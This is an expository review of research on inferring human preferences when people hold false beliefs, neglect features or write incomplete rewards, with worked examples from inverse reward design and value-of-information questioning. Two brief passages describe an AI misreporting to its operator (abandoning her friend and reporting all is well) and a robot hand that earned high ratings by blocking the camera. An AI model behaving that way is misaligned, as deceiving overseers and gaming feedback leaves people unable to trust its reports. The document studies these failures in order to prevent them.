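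One reply is Kosoy's view that human irrationality does not show that people lack a utility function. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues themselves accept that utility functions are useful approximations because they are compact. Their alternative also makes the inference harder in one respect, because it adds hidden stages between what a person values and what she does. They acknowledge that decisions alone may not contain enough information to recover these stages.

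They look to language models for some of what is missing. A model trained on human text seems to learn roughly what words such as "helpful" or "healthy" mean, though they expect it to be a poor model of a person unless it is part of a more structured theory of how people think. The same training might help with mistakes. People often write about what they regret and about what their friends did against their own interests, so a language model may have learned many of the shared assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say cannot be inferred from behaviour, along with people's disagreements about them. Predicting people's choices well would be weak evidence that it models human error correctly. Researchers would also have to check whether the preferences it infers match independent evidence, as De Peuter and colleagues did with the rankings.

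Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues would also change the assistant's goal from maximising a reward inferred from its user to meeting the standards of a good assistant, on which the people affected should agree. A reader of Christiano's post similarly suggested that a system unsure of someone's preferences could protect her ability to choose. Such an assistant might offer the woman a route that avoids the doughnut shop and let her decide, but it would still have to guess whether she would find the offer helpful or insulting.

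## When the operator sees or conceives the situation differently

Unlike the woman at the doughnut shop, who knew what she was buying, some people choose sensibly but have a false or simplified picture of their situation. A system that assumes they share its own picture will misread their choices. This can do serious harm. In Soares's story of the friend in hiding, the system can save money by abandoning the operator's friend, spend the money on the operator's comfort, and report that all is well.

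Suppose the friend's safety is worth 10 to the operator and the extra comfort 2, and that she rates both plans after the event:

| Plan | What happened | What she believes | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the friend | Friend safe, no extra comfort | The same | 10 |
| Abandon the friend and report all is well | Friend in danger, extra comfort | Friend safe, extra comfort | 12 |

Her ratings are honest and follow exactly from her beliefs. But a learner that assumes she knows what happened will infer that safety is worth 10 and comfort 12, so it will abandon the next friend too. A learner with an accurate model of her beliefs can subtract the first rating from the second and infer that comfort is worth only 2.

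Defining reward over states of the world, as Soares recommends, does not prevent this. The first learner does so and still goes wrong, because it attaches her rating to a state she didn't know about. The same error can occur without any deception when a system learns from behaviour.

### Unlocked buildings

*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman called Alice who wants coffee. She strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant and will go there however far it is. One day the bakery is in a courtyard surrounded by buildings. She could walk through some of them, which are unlocked, but she doesn't know that, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who knows about the unlocked buildings and assumes that she does too will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

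Alice plans with what psychologists call a construal, a simplified interpretation of a problem that determines which actions seem possible and what they seem likely to do. People simplify because planning with every detail takes effort. Alice chooses perfectly well among the options she thinks she has, unlike the biased planners in the previous section, whose error is in how they choose.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person plans with the true dynamics $T$, the rule for where each action leads. Rane and colleagues infer her reward $R$ and her construed dynamics $\tilde{T}$ together from her path $\zeta$:

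$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \;\propto\; P(R, \tilde{T}) \prod_t \pi_{(R,\tilde{T})}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_{(R,\tilde{T})}(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that someone who wants $R$ and believes $\tilde{T}$ takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The formula multiplies these probabilities across every step of the path, then multiplies the result by $P(R, \tilde{T})$, the probability the observer gave to that reward and those beliefs together before seeing the path. A detour around an unlocked building is therefore evidence about what she believes, even before she reaches either shop.

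A simpler version that looks only at where she ends up can be worked by hand. Suppose Alice gets coffee on three mornings in three different neighbourhoods. In the first, the bakery is on an open street. In the other two, the only way in is through an unlocked building. When both shops seem reachable she goes to her favourite nine times out of ten, and when only one does she goes there. She visits the bakery on the first morning and the restaurant on the other two. If all four combinations of taste and knowledge start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

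| Prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings? | Probability of her three choices | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.01 |
| Bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.83 |
| Restaurant | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.07 |
| Restaurant | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.09 |

The probability that she prefers the bakery is about 0.83. An observer who assumes she knows about the buildings uses only the two "yes" rows and gets 0.1.

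Without the first morning, the two "no" rows would tie, because someone who thinks she can't reach the bakery goes to the restaurant whatever she prefers. Joint inference can separate a preference from a misunderstanding only if the data include a situation where the misunderstanding makes no difference.

Rane and colleagues tested their joint method on three small grid maps. Each map had a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blue blocks. Walkers could pass through the lighter blue squares in these blocks, called "notches". Four simulated walkers covered every combination of preferring pink or yellow and understanding or not understanding the notches. The walker who preferred pink but didn't understand notches reached the pink goal on only one map. The standard method confidently concluded that this walker preferred yellow, while the joint method inferred pink. When the walkers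 understood notches, the two methods did about equally well.

They also cite a general limit on the damage. Let $R_{\max}$ be the largest reward for a single step, and $\gamma$ the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The difference in value, on the real task, between a plan learned with the person's construal and one learned without it is at most

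$$\frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1 .$$

The last factor, which ranges from 0 to 2, measures how far apart the real and imagined results of an action can be. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, even a slight mismatch of 0.05 allows a loss of 4.5 times the largest reward. But the formula doesn't give a useful limit in Alice's case. She thinks an open door is locked, so the mismatch is 2 and the limit is 180 times the largest reward, although no two plans can differ by more than 20 times that reward. The evidence that large errors do occur comes from the grid maps, where a person's ignorance reversed the inferred preference.

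### What people infer from the same paths

Rane and colleagues then showed the walkers' paths to 100 people as animations. After watching each walker, the participants answered two true-or-false questions, on whether the walker realised she could walk through notches and whether she preferred pink to yellow. The proportions who got the preference right were:

| Walker | Correct about her preference |
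|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |

Most people avoided the standard method's mistake about the last walker, but 30 per cent made it. Across the four walkers, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the joint model's and at 0.76 with the standard model's. With only four data points, the 0.76 correlation is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the difference between the models comes mainly from one walker.

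The instructions also told participants that a walker always goes to her preferred colour if she thinks she can reach it, and that a goal may seem out of reach to someone who isn't paying attention to notches. The experiment therefore shows that people can use this explanation once they have it, but not whether they would think of it themselves when watching a stranger walk past a bakery.

The joint method needed even more help from the researchers, who wrote both possible construals into it. They acknowledge that a hard-coded list would clearly be insufficient outside the laboratory, where a person may have overlooked any of countless things, and they leave larger sets of construals to future work. Such oversights are common. In one example, a shopper buys an expensive product because she hasn't noticed a cheaper one, and a recommender system infers that she likes expensive things. The assistant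 could make the same mistake about the consultant if she had never heard of the railway's discount card.

### Sharing concepts and modelling them

Alice is missing a fact, which a sign on the door would supply, but people can also differ in the concepts they have. A second paper by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, *Concept Alignment* (2024), gives the example of a young child who watches an adult pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. The child believes that the tall glass contains more because the child doesn't yet have the adult's concept of volume. The two may be unable to agree on a fair way to share the juice, even if both want to be fair. A system that assumed the child understood volume as an adult does might interpret a demand for the tall glass as greed.

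Rane and colleagues argue from such cases that people and AI systems need to align their concepts before they can align their values. They say a shared language is not enough for this, and borrow an argument from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and the speaker's behaviour fits all three.

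"Concept alignment" covers two aims, though. One is for the system to understand the world in human terms, which is the 2024 paper's main aim, and the other is for it to represent a particular person's concepts alongside its own, as the joint method does. The second is the one that helps Alice, because a system that adopted her picture of the city would believe that the courtyard was closed and could never tell her about the way through.

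### Feedback on something that didn't happen

Feedback causes the same problem when the person giving it has misunderstood what the system did. In a 2017 OpenAI experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, but the evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and rated it highly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that the system should treat such a rating as a judgement of the behaviour the evaluator believed she saw. A good rating for the hand in front of the ball would then teach the system that grasping is good.

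Their theory describes the person in terms of features, the properties of events that matter to her. It has the following parts:

- $\lambda_i(\xi)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is really present in a course of events $\xi$. Lang and Forré call this function the person's ontology, which is narrower than the usual sense of the word. It is an idealisation, because she may be unable to work out these strengths herself.
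- $\epsilon_i(o)$ is how strongly she believes feature $i$ is present when she observes $o$.
- $w_i$ is how much she likes feature $i$. This is what the system has to learn.
- $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of weights the designer considers possible.

The features, the two functions and $\mathcal{V}$ together make up a human belief model. The true value of events, $G$, and the person's rating, $F$, use the same weights but different feature strengths:

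$$G(\xi) = \sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\, w_i, \qquad F(o) = \sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, w_i$$

Suppose the system knows the whole belief model and all her ratings. It can solve the second equation for the weights and put them into the first. Some ambiguity may remain, because changing the weights by an amount $d$ leaves every rating the same whenever $\sum_i \epsilon_i(o)\, d_i = 0$ for all the observations. The ambiguity is harmless if each such change that $\mathcal{V}$ allows also leaves the true values the same, so that $\sum_i \lambda_i(\xi)\, d_i = 0$ for every possible course of events. Lang and Forré then call the belief model complete. If the designer rules out no weights in advance, completeness is equivalent to a simpler condition, that one can write the true features of every possible course of events as a weighted sum of features she believed she saw:

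$$\lambda(\xi) = \sum_o Z_{\xi o}\, \epsilon(o) \quad \text{for some numbers } Z_{\xi o}$$

The operator with the friend in hiding meets this condition. With features written as (safety, comfort), she believed the outcome was (1, 0) after the first plan and (1, 1) after the second. The second plan's true features were (0, 1), which is her second belief minus her first, so its true value is her second rating minus her first, 12 − 10 = 2. Her ratings therefore determine how she would rate an outcome in which her friend is abandoned, even though she never knowingly rated one.

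### A complete model and an incomplete one

In Lang and Forré's example of a complete model, a system writes stories for a child. It knows that children care about exactly four features, and it knows how strongly the child perceives each one:

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Child's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
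| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Each row is an equation. Multiplying the second by three and subtracting the fourth leaves only the term for moral lessons, whose weight must be 3 × 1 − 4 = −1. The other rows then give weights of −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear telling and 1 for scariness. The system can now predict the rating of a story the child has never heard. A story with scariness 1, non-linear telling 2 and nothing else should get 5, more than any of the first four.

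Prior knowledge can replace a story. Suppose the child never hears story 3, but the designer knows that a child's weights for scariness and moral lessons are always equal and opposite. The system then infers the same four weights from three ratings. If this child were an exception, the inferred weight for scariness would be wrong, and the system could not detect the error from the three ratings.

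The incomplete model concerns an engineer who rates computer programs. Suppose that she gives a security vulnerability a weight of −10, a syntax error −3, simplicity 1 and validity 4. (The weights are made up, and the feature strengths, which are Lang and Forré's, matter only for the algebra.) She fails to notice the vulnerability in program D:

| Program | Real vulnerability | Vulnerability she believes is there | Syntax errors | Simplicity | Validity | Her rating |
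|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

A learner that assumes the operator sees everything infers the correct weights for the last three features. From program D it calculates a weight of 4 − 4 = 0 for vulnerabilities, and concludes that she doesn't mind them. A learner with the correct belief model finds only zeros in the column for what she believes about vulnerabilities, so her ratings are consistent with any weight, including −10, 0 and +100. It can detect from the zeros that the ratings don't determine this weight and that it needs to ask her about vulnerabilities.

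The remedy is to have her also rate a program whose vulnerability she notices. If program E has the same actual features as D, she rates it −10 + 4 = −6, and the learner with the belief model can calculate the correct weight. Her mistake about D no longer matters, because the belief model accounts for it. The learner that assumes she sees everything has two different ratings, 4 and −6, for identical features. If it minimises the squared error, it estimates the weight as −5, half as strong as her real objection.

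### Where a belief model could come from

The engineer's example works because the learner knows she missed the vulnerability in D, but in practice nobody would know what she missed in every program. Lang and Forré accept that designers don't even have an explicit list of the features people use. They therefore prove that the system can use a different model as long as it "covers" the true one, meaning it can represent every combination of true values and ratings that the true model can. If the covering model is also complete, it leads to the same correct values. A linear map guarantees coverage if it translates the system's features into the person's, both for what is present and for what she believes is present.

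They suggest looking for such a model inside a large pretrained network. The network's activations on the full record of events would serve as the true features. For the person's beliefs, they propose three substitutes:

- Give the same network only what the person saw. This suits cases where information is simply missing from her view, and a more capable mind would do no better with it.
- Add a prompt that asks the network to think about the input as a typical human evaluator would.
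- Use an earlier version of the network from partway through its training, which might have some of the same blind spots as a person.

Designers would train a linear readout to predict the person's ratings from the "belief" activations, then apply the same readout to activations from the full record. They would deliberately build something like the human simulator that worried the Alignment Research Center, but use it to interpret her ratings rather than to answer questions.

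Lang and Forré call the imitation of human beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal. A prompt may change what a network writes without changing how it represents the facts internally. If the network still represented the vulnerability in program D while imitating the engineer, the readout would treat her good rating as approval of it. The network must also be capable enough to represent every feature that matters to her, including some she can't assess herself, such as whether a difficult proof is correct. Completeness also requires that, for every harmful feature that can occur, the data include cases where she believes it is present.

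Lang and Forré's article contains theorems and toy examples but no experiments. It assumes that people give numerical ratings and that values add up feature by feature. If people only compare pairs of outcomes, as in most training of language models, the system can at best recover the ratings up to an unknown constant, which can invalidate the guarantee when the features come from a real network. Lang and Forré recommend testing first with simulated people whose features and beliefs the experimenters already know.

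### What people value and why

A correct list of weights may still be a poor guide to new situations. De Font-Reaulx (2025) points out in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that people care about far more outcomes than their behaviour could ever show. He would not like a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had to run away from one. A system has to predict such values from the few it can observe, and he argues that reward functions make this unnecessarily hard.

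His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccination. A system that learns from her behaviour might assign a positive reward to being vaccinated. But she values vaccination only because she wants to avoid flu and believes the vaccine will help. A utility or reward function can record that she values both outcomes, but not that she values one because of the other.

De Font-Reaulx proposes calculating the value of an outcome $o$ from its intrinsic value, $r(o)$, and the difference it makes to other outcomes, $x_1, \ldots, x_n$, according to the person's own world model:

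$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

$\text{Impact}(o, x)$ is the expected value connected with $x$ if $o$ happens, minus the expected value if it doesn't. Suppose flu is worth −100 to Miriam and no flu is worth 0. She believes vaccination lowers her risk of flu from 25 to 5 per cent. Vaccination is worth −5 − (−25) = 20 to her, although its intrinsic value is zero.

Suppose she learns that this year's vaccine doesn't work. The formula now gives it a value of zero, whereas a system that had stored "vaccinated: 20" would keep booking appointments. The formula also predicts that she would value a new drug that prevents flu, even though her behaviour has never involved one. De Font-Reaulx thinks this is how people predict each other's attitudes to events that have never happened, including unprecedented catastrophes. We know that a stranger would object to such a catastrophe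 because it would destroy things we already know the stranger cares about.

The argument is strongest against systems that attach rewards to whatever a person chooses. Inverse reinforcement learning can avoid this because its standard form assumes that people plan ahead. If its world model includes flu, it can give flu a negative reward and predict that Miriam will get vaccinated to avoid it. But her visit to the clinic is also consistent with her simply liking being vaccinated, or with her employer insisting on it. Telling these explanations apart takes more varied evidence, such as what she does in a year when the vaccine doesn't work, and some knowledge of her beliefs. In de Font-Reaulx's example, a man who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. The paper reports no experiment, and its formula needs the person's world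 model as an input, so a system would have to learn that model too.

Even a system that knew the reason might not know how to act on it. De Font-Reaulx imagines someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. The system could help him get cigarettes, which he wants, or act on what he would want if he knew the facts. De Font-Reaulx leaves that choice to further work by engineers and philosophers. Alice's case is easier, since the system can tell her the building is unlocked and see where she goes.

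### Robots that ask about what a teacher neglected

Some recent robotics research deals with a more limited difference between person and machine, in which the person knows about every relevant feature but can't attend to all of them at once. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone teaching a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a cluttered table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so her demonstrations pass a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

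Merker and colleagues express this by giving the noisily rational model a separate β for each feature:

$$P(\tau \mid \theta, \beta) \propto \exp\left(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the path she demonstrates, $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the amount of feature $i$ along it, $\theta_i$ is how much she cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how much attention she pays to it. Only the product $\beta_i \theta_i$ affects the probability. The product is zero if she cares a great deal about the laptop but pays it no attention, and also if she pays it close attention but doesn't care about it. No number of similar demonstrations can distinguish these two cases, so the robot has to change the conditions.

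The robot first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. People tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it, so a wide spread suggests neglect or indifference. What counts as wide depends on the feature, so the robot compares the spread with simulations in which it knows which features the demonstrator was pursuing. A language model removes features that are irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. When learning from these, it assumes a high β for the feature it named and a low one for the others.

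Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Each gave extra demonstrations under three conditions: without guidance, after watching the robot carry out what it had learned so far, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. Merker and colleagues scored the learned reward by the quality of the paths it selected, on a scale from 0 for the worst path to 1 for the best. The score rose by 0.021 after an explanation but fell by 0.018 without guidance and by 0.016 after watching the robot. The differences are statistically clear but small. The experimenters had told everyone about all four goals beforehand, and the explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested only whether asking helps. Only the simulations tested whether the robot can work out what to ask about, and there the method generally did better than asking about features at random.

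*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, October 2026), a follow-up, replaces the extra demonstrations with easier questions, in which the robot shows the person two paths and she picks the one she prefers. Before asking anything, the robot revises what it learned from her demonstrations. It keeps its estimates for the features she taught well, treats every weight as equally plausible for those she neglected, and sets the weights of irrelevant features close to zero. It then chooses the pair of paths whose comparison should tell it most, which automatically favours paths that differ in the neglected features. In simulation, this beat the standard method of choosing questions by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few. In a study with people, revising the estimates and explaining what to look at each improved the learned reward, and combining them improved it further.

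Even with the explanation, the robot assumes that it knows how the person sees the situation. Once it has asked her to concentrate on the distance to a bystander, it interprets her answer as though she had ignored everything else. If she picks a path because the other one looks likely to spill the coffee, the robot will take her answer as evidence of how far she wants it to stay from the bystander.

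Both methods also need a designer or a language model to supply a list of candidate features. They can discover that someone neglected the laptop only because "distance to the laptop" is on the list. Suppose the person steers the cup away from one end of the table because a draught there would cool the coffee. If nobody has listed draughts, the robot can explain the detour only in terms of the laptop, the table, the bystander and the angle of the cup.

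## A robot that meets terrain its designer never considered

A person who steers a cup of coffee around a draught knows about the draught even if the robot has no information about it, but a designer who writes a reward function in advance may leave something out because she never thought of it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer called Alice whose robot has to reach a pot of gold. She expects it to meet grass and dirt paths, so she rewards it for getting there quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot comes to a field of lava, it drives straight in and is destroyed, because Alice's reward has no penalty for lava.

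The robot treated lava as harmless because Alice left it out of the reward. But she designed the reward for maps without lava, where adding a huge lava penalty would have produced the same routes, so the omission is no evidence of whether she minds lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what she wants, and interpret it in light of the places she had in mind when she wrote it.

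### From the written reward to the true one

The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, by their own true standards, in the environment they are designing for. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, one for each kind of terrain, and let $w$ be a candidate for the weights she really has. The probability that she would write $\tilde w$ if $w$ were true is

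$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is how much of each terrain the robot crosses, on average, when it follows $\tilde w$ on the training map. The product $w \cdot \tilde\phi$ is therefore the true value of that behaviour if $w$ is right. This is the noisily rational model again, with β for her reliability, except that what she chooses is a reward function. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate:

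$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w)\,P(w)$$

Suppose the robot can reach the gold on Alice's training map by crossing six squares of dirt or four of grass. She writes a reward of −1 for each square of dirt, −3 for each square of grass, and nothing for lava, which counts as 0. The robot considers six candidates for her true reward. Dirt is −1 in all of them, grass is −3 or −1, and lava is +10, 0 or −10. The robot initially treats all six as equally likely, and Alice could have written any of them. To keep the arithmetic short, let β be 1 and let the robot always take the best route under the reward it has.

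Three of the six rewards send the robot over the dirt and three over the grass. If grass is really −3, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −12, so Alice would write this reward with probability $e^{-6}/(3e^{-6}+3e^{-12}) \approx 0.33$. If grass is really −1, the grass route is worth −4, and the probability is $e^{-6}/(3e^{-6}+3e^{-4}) \approx 0.04$. The robot can therefore be about 89 per cent sure that grass is really −3, as she wrote. The lava weight does not appear in the calculation, so its three values keep their probabilities of one third each.

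With more realistic sets of rewards, $Z(w)$ takes a lot of computation because each reward Alice could have written requires solving a new planning problem. One shortcut Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use is to pretend that she demonstrated the training route β times and then run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

### Planning for the worst candidate

Now the robot reaches a map where it can cross two squares of dirt and two of lava, or take a detour over seven squares of dirt.

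| If lava is really worth | Through the lava | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 18 | −7 |
| 0 | −2 | −7 |
| −10 | −22 | −7 |
| Average | −2 | −7 |
| Worst case | −22 | −7 |

A robot that maximizes the written reward goes through the lava, because that route scores −2 and the detour scores −7. A robot that averages over the candidate rewards does the same. Averaging is equivalent to planning with a single average reward, so the spread among the candidates doesn't affect the robot's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour.

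The worst-case rule depends on where the designer sets the zero point of the rewards. Adding a constant to every option's value under one candidate reward function doesn't affect the choice of a robot that averages over the candidates, but it can change which option has the best worst case. If the designer shifts the values so that one option scores zero under every candidate, that option becomes the default, and the robot chooses another only if it scores above zero under every candidate. If the robot's starting position scores zero, a very uncertain robot stays where it is. If the typical training route scores zero, it tries to travel as it would have in training. The second choice worked better in the trials, perhaps because the test maps were very similar to the training maps.

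The trials took place in a simulated grid called Lavaland and measured how often the robot entered a lava square. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava. When each terrain had its own yes-or-no feature, the cautious robot reliably avoided the lava that the literal robot drove into. The same method dealt with a second kind of mistake, in which two sensors had always agreed in training but one now registered lava as the target. The cautious robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

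In a harder version, the robot had no feature for lava and saw each square only as a list of 50 numbers. The method still worked about as well when Alice's reward was a weighted sum of those numbers. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier had no label for lava, so it was fairly likely to mistake at least one lava square for the target, and the literal robot did worse too.

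These experiments used only simulated designers, whose mistakes followed the model the robot assumed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a cautious robot avoids good surprises along with bad ones. In the table, it gives up a one-in-three chance of earning 18. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be an important way to use the robot's estimate of its own uncertainty.

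### From lava to wind, elevation and brains

Inverse reward design solves part of ambiguity identification by showing the robot which weights the written reward leaves undetermined, but there are a great many of them. Alice's training maps may also have had no strong wind, hills or snow, so her reward doesn't determine their weights either. A robot that assumed the worst about every unfamiliar feature would hardly move, and one that asked about them all would behave like Soares's imaginary system, which asks about wind patterns and elevation differences long before it asks whether people need brains.

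Soares thought researchers could either study how humans learn concepts from few examples or look for a compact criterion that identifies the ambiguities that matter. A natural starting point for such a criterion is disagreement among the hypotheses that still fit the data.

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, define a kind of learning on this basis. For each new case the learner must give a correct answer or say "I don't know", and it learns the true answer only when it says "I don't know". A wrong answer counts as failure, and there must be a limit on how often the learner can decline to answer. Their simplest algorithm works with any finite set of hypotheses, as long as the answers it receives are free of noise:

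1. Start with all the hypotheses.
2. When a case arrives, work out the answer each surviving hypothesis gives.
3. If they all give the same answer, give that answer.
4. If they differ, say "I don't know", observe the true answer, and discard every hypothesis that got it wrong.

Each "I don't know" removes at least one hypothesis, so a learner with $|H|$ hypotheses can output it at most $|H| - 1$ times. In Li and colleagues' example, a fight breaks out at a bar whenever one particular regular is there, unless another particular regular is there to keep the peace. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. With ten regulars there are 10 × 9 = 90 hypotheses, so the algorithm outputs "I don't know" at most 89 times. A learner that memorised the result for every possible group might need to output it 1,024 times.

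With three regulars, Ann, Ben and Carl, the algorithm can predict from the start that there will be no fight when all three are present, because the peacemaker must be among them. If Ann comes alone, it has to output "I don't know". If a fight then breaks out, Ann must be the one who starts fights, and the peacemaker is either Ben or Carl. After that, the algorithm can predict that there will be no fight when Ben comes alone, because both remaining hypotheses imply this.

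If Ben also starts fights, this prediction is wrong, because the set of hypotheses never included the true one, with two troublemakers. The algorithm observes the result only when it outputs "I don't know", so it will repeat the mistake every time Ben comes alone. Alice's robot has the same weakness. If every candidate had given lava a weight of 0 or more, they would all have favoured the route through the lava, and the robot would have taken it with complete confidence.

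Even when the true hypothesis is in the set, a learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" very often. Suppose something is valuable only if it meets several conditions at once, and the learner has to discover which of 40 possible conditions count. A learner that may guess can say "not valuable" whenever it is unsure, and it will make at most 41 mistakes. Li and colleagues show that a learner that may never be wrong can need a number of "I don't know"s that grows like $2^{n/2}$ for $n$ possible conditions, which is about a million for 40. "It looks happy, it is alive and it has a brain" is a rule of this kind, so programmers who insisted on a learner that never guessed might give up long before it learned the rule.

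An agent that detects ambiguity also needs a way to handle it. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, an agent provisionally treats a road of unknown cost as free so that it will try the road and learn the cost. Alice's robot instead treats unknown terrain as dangerous, because trying lava once would destroy the robot.

### Choosing the question worth most

A robot that can ask questions has to choose among them. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, choose the question whose answer should tell the robot most about the true reward $r^*$. If $H$ is uncertainty in bits, the expected information from a question is

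$$H(\text{answer}) - E_{r^*}\left[H(\text{answer} \mid r^*)\right]$$

The first term is large when the robot can't predict Alice's answer. The second is large when Alice herself would be guessing, so subtracting it removes questions that are unpredictable only for that reason.

In their example, Alice is training an assistant to buy flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight in training, a $7 nonstop one, and never notices that she left out the penalty for overnight flights. Inverse reward design learns from this only that the $7 flight was best. The active method asks her to choose between two deliberately incomplete reward functions, one that would make the assistant pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would make it pick an $8 daytime flight. She wouldn't have bought either in training,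 but her choice of the second shows that she dislikes flying overnight. In tests with simulated designers, after as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small questions led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design did. Questions chosen to be informative did substantially better than random ones.

But information can be useless. Suppose Alice's robot, at the edge of the lava, also doesn't know which of four winds she likes best, and considers each equally likely. Asking about the wind would give it 2 bits, while asking whether lava is good, harmless or harmful would give $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits. A robot that maximises information therefore asks about the wind, which is the failure Soares described.

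The alternative is to value a question by how much it improves the robot's next decision. If $x$ is an available action and $a$ a possible answer to question $q$, the value of the question is

$$\text{Value}(q) = \sum_a P(a)\,\max_x E[R(x) \mid a] \;-\; \max_x E[R(x)]$$

The wind is the same on both routes, so knowing her favourite doesn't affect which route is better. If the robot knows about the lava, it scores 18 when lava is good and −2 when lava is harmless. When lava is harmful, it takes the detour and scores −7. The average is 3.

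| Question | Information | Expected reward without the answer | Expected reward with the answer | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which wind do you like best? | 2 bits | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Is lava good, harmless or harmful? | 1.58 bits | −2 | 3 | 5 |

If answering a question is as bad for Alice as losing 1 point, the robot should ask about lava and not mention the wind. Without the answer, a cautious robot would take the detour for −7, so it gains 10 points from the answer before subtracting the 1 point for Alice's effort.

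This is the compact criterion Soares wanted, provided that the robot already has roughly the right candidates and probabilities. The robot will ask about brains only if it gives some weight to the possibility that they matter and is considering a plan that might leave people without them. If it puts that possibility at one in a billion, it may still ask about the wind first. Formulas for the value of information therefore can't replace general knowledge about people.

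Language models have a lot of that knowledge, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses one to fill in the formula. The model proposes a few things the user might mean, scores how well each fits the conversation, simulates the user's answers to possible questions, and estimates how much better it could act with those answers. It asks a question only if the expected improvement over acting at once outweighs the user's effort in answering. On ambiguous factual questions, a version that maximised information was about as accurate as this method, but with GPT-5.4-mini the methods based on uncertainty asked between 1.3 and 2.8 times as many questions.

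They also tested the method on simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With examples of other users to draw on, the method satisfied 56 per cent of new users' preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Always asking did about 6 points worse than the new method. A language model played the user throughout, and later experiments found that people are less obliging. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle in four other settings, including medical diagnosis and flight booking. Its method matched or beat hand-tuned confidence thresholds, with the largest gains where questions were burdensome.

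### Do language models ask without such help?

Underspecified requests are common, even in tests where each question is supposed to have one right answer. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) used a language model to classify the questions in several standard benchmarks and found that about 16 per cent were underspecified in one benchmark and more than half in another. Models did better after the researchers rewrote those questions to be precise.

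*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) compared how often models recognise ambiguous questions with how often they ask for clarification when answering them. It used 1,000 questions from a dataset, 575 of which people had marked as ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", a role that different actresses played in 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most of the ten models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. But when the models were just given the questions to answer, even those that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5 per cent of the ambiguous ones. Models asked even less often when they were also given relevant passages from Wikipedia.

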